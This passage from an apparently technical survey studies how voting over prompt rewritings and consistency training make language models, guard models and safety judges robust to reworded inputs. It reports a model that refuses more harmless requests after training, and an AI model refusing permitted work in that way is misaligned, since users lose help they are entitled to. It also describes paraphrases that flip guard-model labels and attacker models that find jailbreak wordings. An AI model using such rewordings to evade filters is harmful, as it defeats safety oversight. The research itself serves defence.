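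This guarantee, like the earlier one, limits only the mean squared error, so an attacker who knows the sample can look for such bad cases. Suppose a model's scores vary across numberings by a root-mean-square of 0.3, the sample reduces this to 0.15, and the full average has a margin of 0.6. Changing the decision requires a squared error of at least $0.6^2/2 = 0.18$. The mean squared error is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, so at most one numbering in eight can give a different decision. An attacker might find one of these in about eight tries, though an ordinary user would seldom meet one.

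This search no longer helps the attacker if the defender draws new rewritings for each query, and the same is true for any group. The defender can also sort premises alphabetically and run the model once, though the model may do badly on that order. A standard numbering of graph nodes is harder to compute, because it is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same.

### What rewriting gained

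Tahmasebi and Weber compared 16 sampled answers to the original prompt with one sampled answer to each of 16 rewritings. The graph prompts listed a graph's edges, and each rewriting renumbered the nodes and reordered the list. In the last task, the model had to find the tallest of 11 people from ten comparisons. The rewritings for this task reordered the comparisons and switched some between "taller than" and "shorter than". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

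| Task and model | One call | 16 samples of one prompt | 16 rewritings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting edges, 24 nodes, Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 81 | 92 |
| Counting edges, 16 nodes, Phi-4-mini | 71 | 89 | 99 |
| Counting edges, 16 nodes, Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 60 | 70 |
| Counting a node's neighbours, 16 nodes, Qwen2.5-14B | 83 | 85 | 94 |
| Detecting a cycle, 8 nodes, Qwen2.5-7B | 76 | 69 | 65 |
| Finding the tallest person, Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 79 | 99 |

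The gain for edge counting was larger in a separate run on 24-node graphs, where 16 samples of the original prompt reached 83% and 16 rewritings reached 100%. With 64 calls each, the gap narrowed to 89% for sampling and 99.5% for rewriting.

On the same task, Qwen2.5-7B counted the edges correctly under all 16 numberings for only 6% of the graphs, so an attacker who could choose among the 16 would cut the accuracy of a single call to 6%. It was right under a random numbering for 38% of the graphs and under at least one numbering for 93%. The vote's 92% accuracy is close to that last figure, but it was measured on the numbering as submitted, not the worst one.

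Cycle detection got worse because the model has a bias that doesn't depend on the numbering. On graphs without a cycle, Qwen2.5-7B answered "yes" for 62% of the rewritings, and voting makes errors more likely when most answers are wrong. If each answer is independently wrong with probability 0.62, a single answer is right 38% of the time, but a majority vote of 15 answers is right only 17% of the time.

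Across 98 combinations of model, graph task and size, rewriting was significantly better than sampling in 24 and significantly worse in three. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results in each direction, but all three losses were in cycle detection on 8-node graphs, so they probably reflect a real effect. Rewriting mostly helped where a model's answer often changed with the numbering and the model was already fairly good at the task.

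### Rewording is not a group

A paraphrase has no exact inverse. Rewording a sentence and then rewording the result rarely restores the original, and a long chain of paraphrases can drift to a different meaning. We also can't list every paraphrase to average over, so the paraphrases used for a reworded prompt may not match those used for the original, and the guarantee of invariance fails.

To test what effect paraphrases still have, Tahmasebi and Weber had Phi-4-mini reword the graph descriptions and kept only the versions from which a second language-model call recovered exactly the right edges. For 12-node graphs, 88% of the rewordings passed this check, but for 24-node graphs only 67% did. Some of the rejected versions may have been correct, since the check itself relied on a language model.

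On 12-node graphs, Qwen2.5-7B counted edges correctly 99% of the time when it voted over the versions that passed the check, compared with 89% when it sampled one version repeatedly. On 24-node graphs the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. Averaging over all the surviving paraphrases of these larger graphs gave the right answer 87% of the time, while averaging over exact rewritings gave it every time. When Qwen2.5-7B did its own paraphrasing, most of its versions failed the check, many of the rest were near duplicates, and voting barely improved its edge counting.

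Paraphrase voting also gives small gains on general questions. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on six benchmarks, with no attacker involved. Voting over two to six paraphrases raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points over a single call and beat repeated sampling on five of the six. Voting over copies with typing errors gained only 1.2 points, although the answers disagreed more often (on 38% of questions, against 27% for paraphrases). Changing the wording and the accompanying image together did worse than a single call. Disagreement between copies therefore helps only if the copies keep the original meaning.

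### Filters that screen harmful requests

Rewording can get harmful content past a filter. Averaging could protect a filter against a fixed, listed set of reversible rewritings. For example, if a request contains a list of five items whose order carries no meaning, the filter can average its scores over all 120 orders, and no reordering will change the result. But the guarantee would not cover any other rewording, and a person who can word the request freely has no reason to use only the listed rewritings.

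*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open *guard models* on paraphrased replies. Guard models are classifiers that judge whether a language model's reply is safe. When a guard model had confidently rated a reply unsafe, at least one paraphrase flipped the label in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. For replies confidently rated safe, the figure was below 1%. The unsafe figures are probably rough, since values such as exactly 50% and 75% suggest that few replies were confidently rated unsafe. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked their meaning, so some of the flips may reflect real changes in meaning.

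They then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. When the target was the mean score, the models became more consistent, but partly because all their scores rose, and accuracy on a benchmark with human labels fell by about 1% in relative terms. The mean is a poor target because a few safe-looking paraphrases can raise it. Suppose five versions of a harmful reply get safety scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.95 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.52, which counts as safe, although three of the five versions score as unsafe.

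Pinneri and Louizos got better results with a target that depends on how the scores are distributed. If a few versions score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.2 in the example. If a few score much lower, it is the 75th percentile, and otherwise it is slightly below the middle. With this target, accuracy rose by 2% to 3% in relative terms. The average share of replies with a flipped label fell from 45% to 25% for the larger version of LLaMA Guard and from 28% to 9% for the larger Granite Guardian.

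The improvement carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as pirate talk. Both models changed their rating on fewer of the replies they had confidently rated unsafe, but on more of those they had confidently rated safe. Granite Guardian changed its rating on 27% of the confidently safe replies, up from 19%.

### Judges that read a written policy

Some filters are general language models that judge cases against a written safety policy. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether such judges keep their verdicts when only the policy's wording changes. The judges labelled records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Three people checked that each rewritten policy had the same force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default verdict and risk threshold as the original.

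The judges sometimes changed their verdict on an identical prompt, even at temperature zero. Weng and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of these changes from the share of verdicts that flipped after a rewrite.

| Judge | Flips when the prompt is identical | Extra flips from equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
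| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% |

Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy had the largest effect on two of the judges, flipping an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts and 6.4% of Claude Haiku's. Between 18% and 43% of each judge's flips occurred after equivalent rewrites on cases that human annotators had found clear. That share was 31% for GPT-5.6-sol, the only large judge tested, but it flipped no more often after a rewrite than on a plain rerun, so its flips probably come from run-to-run randomness, not the wording.

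This randomness also affects group averaging, because the proof assumes that the model always gives the same scores for the same input. If it doesn't, even a vote over all 24 orders of four options can occasionally change between queries, so the defence is no longer guaranteed to work and has a small probability of failure.

Some changes to the policy should change a judge's verdicts. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. An average over policy wordings should therefore include only versions with the same meaning. Weng and colleagues leave open whether such an average would make verdicts steadier without lowering accuracy. The attacker usually doesn't choose the policy's wording, so the average would mainly reduce accidental errors and do little against attacks that reword the case.

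### Training a model to answer consistently

Consistency training builds the invariance into the model by teaching it to answer an altered prompt as it would the clean one. For prompts with an exact group, ordinary training on rewritten examples can be enough. Tahmasebi and Weber trained a small network to count the edges of 10-node graphs in one standard format. It was always right in that format and 85% of the time on a random rewriting. Averaging over 16 rewritings raised that 85% to 99.5%. A network trained on random rewritings throughout gave the same answer for every version they tested, so averaging made no difference.

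Open-ended changes are harder because the training examples cover only a few of them. The older method records a model's answers to clean prompts once and then trains the model to give those answers to the altered prompts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, keep a frozen copy of the model and let the model in training write its own answers. For each word or word fragment $y_t$ of an answer, they compute

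$$\log p_{\text{training}}(y_t \mid \text{altered prompt}) - \log p_{\text{frozen}}(y_t \mid \text{clean prompt}),$$

with the earlier part of the answer given in both terms. Training reduces this difference, so the model learns to write what the frozen copy would have found likely without the alteration.

Han and colleagues tested the method on models with roughly 4 to 30 billion parameters. When a user's prompt asserted a wrong answer, undefended models adopted it 15.4% of the time, models trained with the older method 11.2%, and models trained with the new method 8.1%. They also trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, to find wordings that would make it comply with harmful requests. When the requests had not appeared in training, models trained with the new method blocked about 99% of these attacks, and undefended models blocked about 3%. The paper gives conflicting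 figures for the older method, an average of 87% in the abstract and about 95% in the results section.

Averaging would leave the model's weights unchanged, while retraining can damage its other abilities. The older method lowered one model's score on a mathematics test by 28 points. The new method mostly avoided such losses, although Llama-3.1-8B refused harmless requests more often after it was trained to mention safety hazards. The new method also needs a clean prompt on which the model already behaves well.

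Consistency training needs only one call per request once the model is in use, but it gives no certificate. The 99% figure comes from a test with one kind of attacker and 100 requests, and a better attacker might succeed more often. As with the fine-tuned models in *The Evaluation Game*, the protection may also weaken on wordings far from the training examples.
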